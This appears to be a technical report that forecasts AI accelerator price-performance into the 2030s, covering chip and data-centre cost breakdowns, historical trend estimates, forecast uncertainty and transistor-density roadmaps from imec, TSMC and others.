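# Projected price-performance of AI accelerators through the 2030s

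## What price-performance measures and what a dollar of compute pays for

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An accelerator's price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. For decades that amount rose each year, mainly because transistors, the switches on a chip, became smaller and cheaper. They now shrink more slowly and may have stopped getting cheaper. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depends on what else can raise price-performance (chip design, shorter number formats, memory, packaging, optical links, lower prices) and on the share of a system's cost that each of these affects. The accelerator itself accounts for well under half the cost of a working system.

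Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many of these a chip completes each second. The number format sets how many bits store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and other formats use 8 or 4. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, but the same chip can process more numbers per second with them.

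Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, illustrates how the manufacturing terms fit together. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc twelve inches across, and cuts it into dies. Some dies have flaws, and the yield is the share that work. The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology, with names such as N3 or N2 that no longer correspond to any physical length. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a wafer on the B200's node costs $17,000 and that the yield is about 60%. A wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, so about 39 work, at about $440 each. The B200 uses two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

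### The compute identity

One equation underlies the whole subject:

compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of running time

A company that spends $1 billion on a system that gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar and runs it for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, gets 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending doubles each year, price-performance rises 1.4x a year and running time stays the same, compute grows 2.8x a year. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 170, which is 32 from higher spending times 5.4 from better hardware. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only 5.4x.

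Growth in real training systems has depended about as heavily on spending. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares the 100,000-chip clusters of 2024, built with H100s from the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, with the site that OpenAI's partners were building at Abilene, Texas, for 2026. He estimates that peak FLOP/s rises elevenfold in two years, or 3.3x a year. Cost rises from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, or 2.35x a year, and improved price-performance accounts for the remaining 1.42x a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth.

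### Four different prices

"Per dollar" can refer to at least four sums, and for a Blackwell chip they differ more than tenfold.

The smallest cost figure for an accelerator is what its maker spends to produce it. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging and $900 for the two logic dies. Failed packages add about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700), because Nvidia cannot recover the dies and memory inside them. Power components, the circuit board and assembly make up the remaining $500 or so. The total excludes research, software and networking.

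The purchase price is what a customer pays for the card or module. For a B200 that is $30,000–40,000, most of it Nvidia's gross margin. Most published trends use this price, partly because it is the easiest to find, but it is hard to compare between companies. Google and Amazon long kept their accelerators for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch warns that some of the TPU's lead comes from the margin that Nvidia's customers pay and Google does not.

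The all-in cost adds the server, network, building, power equipment and cooling to the price of the chip. Blackwell chips mostly sell in racks of 72. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com) reports an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein of $5.9 million all-in per rack, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical plant around it. That is about $82,000 per chip, and Nesov's $55,000 for the same generation looks low by comparison. Rack prices also change quickly between versions. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) gives about $5 million for a rack of the newer GB300, based on recent purchase orders and excluding the building.

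Lifetime cost spreads the all-in cost over the years of service and adds electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch AI modelled a data centre with one gigawatt (GW) of Blackwell racks and estimated its lifetime cost at $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. The model turns each capital cost into a yearly charge that covers wear and the return investors expect. Each $1,000 spent on servers adds $240 a year, while the same sum spent on buildings adds $130 because buildings last longer.

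Epoch estimates that electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, about 7% of the total. It assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and a site that draws 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. Bernstein's estimate of $1.3 billion assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a full gigawatt drawn continuously. Both figures are small next to the uncertainty about how long the chips stay useful. Epoch's estimate of the total yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

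### What counts as performance

Performance is as hard to pin down as price. Most comparisons use peak FLOP/s, the figure on the maker's specification sheet, which real programs never reach. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs. Memory delays, communication between chips and power limits account for the shortfall. Even in tests designed to maximise throughput, the H100's generation reached about 80% of peak, Blackwell somewhere in the 70s and AMD's MI300 series the 50s or 60s. Makers calculate the peak from a chip's highest clock speed, which it cannot draw enough power to sustain.

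Dividing cost by utilization gives the number that a buyer cares about:

cost per delivered FLOP = cost per peak FLOP ÷ utilization

Patel and colleagues apply this to Google's seventh-generation TPU. By their estimate, Google pays so much less per peak FLOP that a TPU at 15% utilization matches a GB300 at 30%. If Google's engineers reach 40%, a delivered FLOP costs them 15/40 of the GB300 price, a saving of about 62%. For Anthropic, which rents the chips and pays Google's margin, the saving is 52%. The 40% is an assumption, however. In the only third-party measurement so far, SemiAnalysis ran open models on the same TPU in 2026 and found up to 1.5x the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B200 and B300, well below the 2x or more that the 2025 estimates imply. That test covered inference (running a finished model) and relied on software that Google was still developing for outside customers,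 so it does not show how the chips compare for training.

Utilization affects growth rates only when it changes. A constant 30% cancels out in a comparison of two generations, but a fall from 30% to 25% would leave the newer one with a sixth less performance per dollar than it would have had at 30%.

Price-performance also depends on how one accounts for number formats. One approach is to count operations in a fixed format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* does this with FP32, using purchase prices and leaving out running costs. A fixed format keeps the measure consistent over time, but most AI training has moved to shorter formats, and chip designers have shifted their effort to those formats too. Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead adjusts for format length by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does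 10^15 operations a second in FP16 has a TPP of 16 × 10^15, and if it does twice as many in FP8, its TPP is the same.

When a designer adds FP4 circuits that run twice as fast as the FP8 ones, FLOP/s in the best available format doubles, while TPP and FP32 performance stay the same. All three measures are correct, and a buyer whose model works well in FP4 does get twice the useful work. But a "2x gain" means little without the number format, so this report states the format for its growth rates wherever the source gives it.

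### Where the money goes

Analysts usually price AI data centres by the gigawatt because electrical power limits their size. Bernstein puts the total for Blackwell at $35 billion per GW. The breakdown below combines Bernstein's shares for GPUs and networking, as reposted by the blog Techflie (2025), with the split between computing hardware and physical plant. Rows with "about" come from rounded figures or subtraction.

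| Component | Share of all-in cost | Billion dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including their memory | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| Other server hardware and storage | about 6% | 2 |
| Power and cooling equipment | about 33% | 12 |
| Building, land and the rest | about 9% | 3 |

Memory has no row of its own because Nvidia sells it as part of the accelerator, but Epoch's production costs give an estimate of its share. Nvidia spends $2,900 per chip on HBM, which is 8% of a $35,000 chip price and therefore about 3% of the all-in cost. The logic dies, the part that a better process node improves directly, are about 1%. This is consistent with Bernstein's own estimate that TSMC gets 2.5–3% of the total, or $1.1 billion per GW, for dies and related work on the GPUs. TD Cowen, another brokerage, estimates $1.3 billion.

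Other totals differ, partly because "per gigawatt" has two meanings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per GW of power that reaches the servers, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The same facilities cost closer to $30 billion per GW of power for the whole site, including cooling. Nvidia's estimate is higher, at $50–60 billion. Vera Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, and the chairman of Foxconn, which builds Nvidia's servers, expects it to cost up to $47 billion per GW. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks would therefore cost $32 billion, or 69% of the total, close to Epoch's 68% for computing hardware. Bernstein puts the share at 58%. The dollar totals are less certain than the proportions, but the cost-share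 calculations below need only the proportions.

### The cost-share rule

The breakdown limits what any single improvement can do. Set the cost of a system to 1, and let one part have a share s of it. If that part becomes k times cheaper, its cost falls from s to s/k and the rest stays at 1 − s. The new total is 1 − s + s/k, for the same computation, so price-performance rises by the factor

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

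If accelerators make up 39% of the all-in cost, halving their price reduces the total to 0.61 + 0.195 = 0.805 of its original value, which improves price-performance 1.24x. Even free accelerators would improve it only 1/0.61, or 1.64x. Halving the cost of the logic dies alone, which make up about 1% of the all-in cost, improves it only 1.005x.

The rule also means that each successive halving of accelerator cost helps less. After the first, accelerators make up only 24% of the reduced total cost, so a second halving improves the whole system's price-performance by 1.14x and a third by 1.07x. If accelerators became 1.4x cheaper every year for five years while everything else kept its price, the whole system would improve by 1.47x, or 1.08x a year. When several parts get cheaper at once, the new total cost, as a fraction of the old, is the sum of each part's original share divided by the factor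 by which that part got cheaper. Sustaining 1.4x a year for the whole system requires most of the large cost components to get cheaper together.

The gain from cheaper computing hardware depends on how cost is measured. By Epoch's figures, this hardware is 68% of capital cost but about 80% of the yearly capital charge, because it wears out sooner. Halving its price improves all-in price-performance by 1.5x measured by capital cost, and by nearly 1.7x measured by the yearly charge.

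Making a chip faster at the same price and power has a much larger effect than making parts cheaper, because the network, building and cooling then serve more computation at no extra cost. If each chip does twice the work, the whole system's price-performance doubles, provided the network and memory can keep up. But faster chips usually draw more power, which raises the cost of the power and cooling equipment, a third of the cost of building the system. If the new chip does twice the work on 1.5 times the power, the system costs 0.67 + 0.33 × 1.5 = 1.17 times as much, and the gain falls from 2x to 1.7x. Energy efficiency affects price-performance mainly through the cost of this equipment, such as transformers, generators and chillers, because electricity is only about 7% of lifetime cost.

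## How fast price-performance has improved since 2006

Published estimates of the yearly gain in price-performance run from about 1.2x to 1.5x, which compound to roughly sixfold and 58-fold over ten years. The estimates differ mostly because analysts counted different things, though poor price data have also contributed. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, tried to check whether the price of computing was still falling at its old pace and found conflicting figures almost everywhere. Her two best sources, the theoretical speed of GPUs and a collection of benchmark scores, suggested that a tenfold fall in price was taking about twelve years instead of four, which means the yearly gain had dropped from 1.8x to 1.2x.

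### The published series

In 2022 Epoch AI assembled a larger sample of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each card's peak FP32 speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend, which showed FLOP/s per dollar doubling every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 cards that machine-learning researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the cards that offered the best value in any given month. Epoch suspected that the machine-learning cards seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had moved to better cards over time, and it settled on about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time.

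Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) narrowed the sample to accelerators that appear in notable AI experiments, 33 of them with usable prices. Epoch adjusted release prices for inflation. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's TPUs, it estimated a price from the rental rate on Google's cloud, assuming a 40% profit margin. FP32 computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Epoch warned that FP32 understates the performance of AI chips because it ignores the circuits that do most of their computation. The H100 runs FP16 about 15 times as fast as FP32. The best value in FP32 was a consumer graphics card from AMD, but an Nvidia gaming card using a 4-bit format offered about ten times the value.

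A year later, Rahman (2024) gave Epoch AI's estimate for leading data-centre GPUs in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. For this series, Epoch divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and the links between chips. It deflated prices with a producer price index.

For its 2026 series, Epoch AI estimated quarterly unit sales of 24 accelerators from 2023 to 2025, then divided their combined TPP by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent. The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

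| Series | Chips | Performance counted | Price | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Price of the card | 1.33x |
| Epoch AI, 2022, subset | 91 GPUs | FP16 | Price of the card | 1.35x |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning accelerators | FP32 | Release price, or derived from rental | 1.39x |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak speed | Share of a whole server | about 1.3x |
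| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending | TPP | Estimated price paid | 1.49x |

Inflation adjustment explains little of the spread in estimates, since the 2026 series grows 45% a year without it and 49% with it. The treatment of price matters somewhat more. A release price is fixed, whereas the 2026 series lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 and counts Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost.

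The 2022 and 2023 trends count each chip model on offer once, while the 2026 series weights chips by spending, so it measures what the average dollar bought. By the end of 2025, the best chip available, Google's TPU v6e, gave 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times that average. A shift in purchases from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise the series even if no chip improved.

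### What a three-year window can support

The 49% annual growth was uneven. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year because most spending throughout that period went to the H100. Blackwell's share of spending then rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. This rapid growth was mostly over by the end of 2025. Weighting Epoch's chip figures by spending gives a gain of only 2–3% between the third and fourth quarters.

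The window therefore contains one change of generation, and the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Price-performance rose 2.5x between the first quarter and the last, two and three-quarter years apart, which is 1.40x a year, compared with the fitted 1.49x. It rose 2.9x from the H100 at its early-2023 price to the GB300, or about 1.44x a year over the 2.9 years between their releases. Epoch's 36–66% interval comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it captures the scatter around the fitted line but not the chance that the next generation comes later or costs more. The series does establish the size of the step from the H100 to Blackwell.

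### From the P100 to the GB300

Comparing chips released years apart smooths out the product cycle. Nvidia released the P100 data-centre GPU in April 2016 and the GB300 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the TPP, giving it 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those 9.4 years, performance rose 1.76x a year on average and price 1.20x, so price-performance improved 1.47x a year.

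The number format affects this answer more than anything else. Epoch AI also lists both chips' peak speeds in FP32 and FP16, so the comparison can be repeated in those formats at the same prices.

| Performance counted | Speed, GB300 ÷ P100 | Performance per dollar | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8.6x | 1.6x | 1.05x |
| FP16 | 130x | 24x | 1.40x |
| TPP | 200x | 37x | 1.47x |
| Operations in each chip's shortest fast format (FP16, then FP4) | about 800x | about 145x | 1.70x |

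Buyers who still needed FP32 gained almost no price-performance in nine years because Nvidia gave the space on its chips to shorter formats, while buyers whose models run in FP4 gained about 145-fold. The FP32 trends of 2022 and 2023 come from a period when FP32 speed was still rising steadily and no longer describe what AI developers buy.

Even TPP, which is meant to cancel out format length, rises somewhat with the shift to shorter formats. An FP4 number has a quarter of the bits of an FP16 number, so one would expect the GB300 to run FP4 four times as fast, but Epoch's 200x implies about six times. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia replaced many of the 64-bit circuits used in scientific computing with FP4 and FP6 circuits, which raised FP4 speed by more than 50% over the previous Blackwell chip. Nvidia can repurpose that area only once. Without this extra FP4 speed, the improvement from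 the H100 to the GB300 falls from 2.9x to 1.9x, or about 1.25x a year.

### Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin chips reached the market in the second half of 2026. Nvidia has not published a price, but Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per GPU for large buyers. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, that is 57% more than a Blackwell GPU in the same analysis. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 35 × 10^15 FP4 operations a second for Rubin, below Nvidia's headline figure of 50 × 10^15. The Blackwell-generation GB300 does about 15 × 10^15. Rubin therefore does 2.3 times as much FP4 work for 1.57 times the price, which improves FP4 performance per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 in roughly a year. In TF32, Nvidia's 19-bit training format, the gain is only 1.06x.

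The rack prices are less encouraging. Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin rack at $7.8 million and a GB300 rack at about $4 million, and both hold 72 GPUs. At those prices, FP4 performance per dollar improves by 1.2x. The difference comes largely from memory, which Morgan Stanley lists separately from the GPUs and which rose from under $0.4 million to $2 million per rack. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a higher estimate that would erase nearly all of the gain if a GB300 rack still cost $4 million. Tom's Hardware has reported lower quotes of $5–7 million for Rubin racks, which would mean a gain of 1.3x to 1.9x over a $4 million GB300 rack. A fair range for the first year of Rubin is therefore 1.0x to 1.9x, depending on which prices are right.

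NVIDIA claims much larger gains over Blackwell, with training needing a quarter as many GPUs and inference costing a tenth as much per token. These figures are for whole systems on selected workloads, and peak speed alone does not account for them.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the growth in speed per chip into the factors below. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), his slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference, he reported a thousandfold rise in peak inference speed, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he put the rise from the K20X to the B200 at 5,000-fold. The factors multiply to roughly these totals.

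| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, 10 years | K20X to B200, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Larger total die area | none | 2x |

A thousandfold gain in ten years is 2.0x a year, which roughly matches "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25x every five years, or 1.9x a year. Epoch AI compared that claim with its own price data in 2022 and found it far too steep. Dally's figure and Epoch's finding can both be right, because Dally counts operations per chip in whatever format is fastest, while Epoch counted FP32 operations per dollar. Dally also puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250x over the twelve years, which means that the B200 draws about four times the power of the K20X.

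These factors differ greatly in how much they can improve again. Complex instructions were a one-time gain. On an older GPU, each instruction performed one or a few multiplications, and fetching and decoding it along with its data took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by the FP16 multiply-and-add itself. Newer instructions perform a whole small matrix multiplication and use 110 to 160 picojoules, and Dally puts the overhead at 16–22%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would reduce energy use by at most a factor of about 1.2.

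Number formats can get only a little shorter. The move from FP32 to FP4 was three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The A100 and H100 can skip two of every four weights, but only if developers have first pruned the model to fit that pattern, so many buyers never get the 2x speedup. Dally would like chips to exploit models with even fewer nonzero weights.

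Nvidia can add more dies to a package as long as it can power, cool and connect them. But each die costs money, so this raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar. The remaining factor is the manufacturing process, which contributed 1.10x a year in both versions of Dally's breakdown. It is the only factor in the table that improved in steady steps rather than through a few redesigns.

In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another 10x more efficient, but he gave no date. If that took ten years, the gain would be 1.26x a year. He still credited design over process technology in a lecture in Singapore for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

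### How far a trend can be extrapolated

Even a well-measured trend becomes a weak guide after a decade. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how weak, using historical costs for 53 technologies from transistors to polystyrene. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

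Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology improves, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Under this model a bad year is not made up later. Costs continue from wherever the shock left them, so errors accumulate. A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead should expect a mean squared error, in logarithms, of

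K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The τ²/m term comes from estimating μ on limited data, and it is the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. The factor in front corrects for estimating K as well.

Epoch's 2022 sample spans fifteen yearly changes with an average gain of 1.33x, or 0.28 in logarithms. Epoch did not publish a value for K, the standard deviation of the yearly log changes, but Farmer and Lafond found 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. Across all their technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the logarithmic rate of improvement, which gives 0.23 for Epoch's sample. The central forecast is a 17-fold gain over ten years. The 90% interval extends on either side of the central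 forecast by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.9 after five and 5.4 after ten. The ten-year forecast therefore ranges from about 3x to 90x, or from 1.12x to 1.57x a year. Every growth rate in the first table above lies inside that annual range.

With only five yearly changes and the same K, the ten-year interval widens to a factor of about 15 in either direction. With three, the formula has no finite value, so the 2026 series cannot support a ten-year forecast by this method.

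Spurts like Blackwell's add to the problem. Farmer and Lafond found that in many technologies good years tend to follow good years, and they gave a version of the formula that accounts for this. With the modest correlation they measured for transistors, the 5.4 becomes about 7.

They tested the method by hiding the later data and forecasting it from the earlier data, thousands of times, and the errors grew roughly as predicted. The test was easier than forecasting AI chips for two reasons. They kept only technologies with a statistically significant record of improvement and dropped thirteen others, so a technology whose progress stalled early was less likely to be in the sample. They also noted that forecasts are worse when the unit being priced changes over time, and the FLOP that AI developers buy has shrunk from 32 bits to 4. The method also ignores causes, so it can't account for the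 fact that the gains from complex instructions are nearly used up.

Wright's law ties progress to production instead of time, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with a simple time trend across many technologies, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods' errors were similar in size and direction. Quarterly spending on AI chips in Epoch's 2026 series rose from under $4 billion to $60 billion in three years, so cumulative output was doubling very quickly. If spending levelled off, each further doubling would take longer than the last, and yearly gains would shrink under Wright's law but continue at the same rate under a time trend.

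## Transistor density: the roadmap to 2038 and the physical limits

In Dally's breakdown, the manufacturing process improved Nvidia's chips by about 1.10x a year, partly by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre. In the most detailed public roadmap, logic density grows at about the same rate through 2038. That rate applies only to logic circuits, which fill about half of a typical chip, and from about 2033 it depends on a kind of transistor that no factory yet makes in volume.

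### What sets the size of a logic cell

Chip designers do not place transistors one at a time. They assemble a chip from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one logical function. All the cells in a library have the same height, and their width varies with the function in steps of one gate pitch. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and the gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next. The usual yardstick for density is therefore

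cell footprint = gate pitch × cell height

The 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian institute that develops manufacturing technology with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, gives the current N2 generation a gate pitch of 48 nanometres (nm) and a cell height of 132 nm. These are the dimensions of the unit from which designers build all cells, as Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* explains. A two-input NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, so it covers about 19,000 square nanometres, which works out at 210 million transistors per square millimetre. The newsletter More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) lists 236 million for TSMC's actual N2, using a formula that averages a small cell and a large one.

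Cell height is the number of tracks multiplied by the metal pitch. A track is a lane for one metal wire running across the cell, and the metal pitch is the spacing between wires. At N2, six tracks at a 22 nm pitch give a cell height of 132 nm.

### Why the gate pitch stops shrinking

Each gate pitch has to hold one gate, one metal contact and two insulating spacers that keep the gate and contact apart:

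gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

A 2024 SemiWiki analysis used data from the chip-teardown firm TechInsights to examine how far each part of the pitch can shrink. If the gate is too short, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off. The minimum gate length depends on the thickness of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. It was about 30 nm in old flat transistors, and channels about 5 nm thick allow much shorter gates. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC said that gate length could shrink no further once it had reached 12–14 nm on its N3B process. The contact and spacers also have little room to shrink, because a narrower contact has more electrical resistance and a thinner spacer increases the capacitance between gate and contact, which slows switching. With a 14 nm gate, a pitch of 42 nm leaves 28 nm for the contact and both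 spacers.

Forecasters have long expected this limit and have repeatedly moved its date. According to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, engineers writing an early white paper for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) saw no room for contacts beyond 2024. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projected that basic dimensions would level off around 2028. In imec's 2026 roadmap, the gate pitch falls to 42 nm at the A10 node around 2030 and stays there through A5. That is only slightly below the 45 nm gate pitch of TSMC's N3, which has been in production since 2023.

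### How cells keep getting shorter

A logic cell needs both n-type and p-type transistors, which switch on at opposite gate voltages. In today's cells they sit side by side, and both the transistors and the gap between them take up cell height.

Before N2, TSMC used FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon. A transistor often needed several fins side by side to carry enough current. Nanosheet transistors instead stack thin horizontal sheets, with the gate on all four sides of each sheet. One stack can replace several fins, so the cell can be shorter.

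imec proposes extending nanosheets to A10 with a variant called the forksheet, in which an insulating wall lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, which imec published in June 2025, gave a cell height of 90 nm at A10. The 2026 roadmap raises that to 98 nm.

On most chips, power wires also take up room on the front of the wafer, alongside the signal wires, and power may pass through 15 or more metal layers to reach the transistors. Backside power delivery frees that room by moving the power wires to the other face of the wafer. TSMC's A16 process is a good test of the benefit because it is essentially N2P, an improved N2, with backside power added. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives its density gain as 1.07x to 1.10x, most of which a chipmaker can get only once.

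The largest change is the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors vertically, so the gap between them no longer adds to the cell height.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch × cell height, nm | Tracks | Footprint, nm² | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 × 132 | 6 | 6,336 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22x |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.26x |
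| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.23x |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 1.25x |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 1.38x |

From N2 to A3, cells become 3.25 times denser in thirteen years, or 1.095x a year. Shorter cells contribute a factor of 2.64 and the tighter gate pitch a factor of 1.23. Density would double about every seven and a half years, compared with the 18 to 24 months usually quoted for Moore's law, but this is not much slower than TSMC's recent pace. More Than Moore lists TSMC's density as 108 million transistors per square millimetre at N7, which entered production in 2018, and 236 million at N2 in 2025, an increase of 1.12x a year.

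The gains are 1.08x a year up to A10, which needs only nanosheets and forksheets, and about 1.10x a year after that. So imec expects progress to speed up slightly as it starts to rely on less proven technology. A3 may also need hyper-NA lithography, which uses a generation of printing machines beyond the newest ones chipmakers are now installing.

### TSMC's announcements and TechInsights' projection

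TSMC makes the dies for Nvidia's GPUs, so its plans matter more to AI buyers than those of imec, a research institute. So far the two roadmaps agree on the next node. TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would enter production in 2028 with over 20% more logic density than N2, compared with 22% more in imec's roadmap. TSMC (2026) added A13, which takes 6% less area than A14 and follows a year later. Together, the two nodes would make logic about 1.3 times denser than N2 in four years, or 1.07x a year.

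A13 is mainly for phones and other consumer devices. TSMC now plans a separate line for AI and high-performance chips, with backside power and a new node every two years. The first node is A16, which Tom's Hardware reports has moved from 2026 to 2027. TSMC says the process will be ready in 2026 but customers' products will reach volume a year later. A12 follows in 2029. TSMC has not said how much denser A12 will be, but if it improves on A16 by as much as A14 does on N2, the AI line will also reach about 1.3x the density of N2P by 2029.

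For the 2030s, the main alternative to imec's projection is the one on SemiWiki. In it, logic density rises from under 300 million transistors per square millimetre in 2024 to about 757 million by 2034. That is at least 2.5x in ten years, or about 1.10x a year, almost the same rate as imec's. But the projection assumed that CFETs would arrive around 2029, and imec's roadmap now has them at A7 in 2033. If N2 has about 300 million transistors per square millimetre, by TechInsights' count, imec's cells would reach 757 million around 2036.

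Roadmap dates tend to slip. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* gave imec's earlier dates as 2024 for 2 nm and around 2030 for A7. 2 nm came about a year late, and imec has moved A7 back by three years. If A3 also came three years late, in 2041, the yearly gain would fall from 1.095x to 1.08x.

The last step now in view is to replace silicon channels with "2D" materials less than a nanometre thick. These could work with gates about 5 nm long, which would reduce the gate pitch to about 30 nm. TechInsights estimates that this, with cells 50 nm high, would give about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, though not before the mid to late 2030s. Intel (2023) has made prototype transistors of both types with such materials. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) describes stacked transistors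 with 2D channels as the end point of imec's plan, which runs to an A2 node around 2041.

### How close stacked transistors are

Researchers have made working CFETs for several years, but making billions of them on one chip is still a problem. *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes working devices at the gate pitch that imec assigns to N2.

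There are two ways to build CFETs. A monolithic CFET starts from one tall stack of silicon layers, and the factory shapes both transistors in a single sequence of steps. This requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. In a sequential CFET, the factory makes one layer of transistors, bonds fresh silicon on top and builds the second layer there. The steps are simpler, but some have to be done twice, and bonding distorts the wafer and makes the two layers harder to align. In both cases, heat from making the upper transistor can damage the lower one.

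imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, considers the monolithic version the quicker route to production. Its researchers found a better way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer, which raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45% to 85%. That is a large improvement, but three in every twenty still failed. imec also leaves A7 open. Chipmakers could push nanosheets to their limit there, or split a chip into bonded layers that each use a different process, instead of moving to CFETs.

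IBM is more optimistic about timing. In 2026 it announced NanoStack, a sequential CFET that it expects on the market around 2031. The upper transistor sits slightly to one side of the lower one, so wires can reach both directly. More Than Moore calculates a footprint of 2,958 nm², compared with 6,045 nm² for IBM's 2 nm cells, which puts NanoStack between imec's A7 and A5. IBM's headline density was 666 million transistors per square millimetre, but the standard formula gives between about 382 million and 548 million. Chips now on sale have also yet to reach the best-case density of the 2 nm technology IBM announced in 2021, which is another reason for caution.

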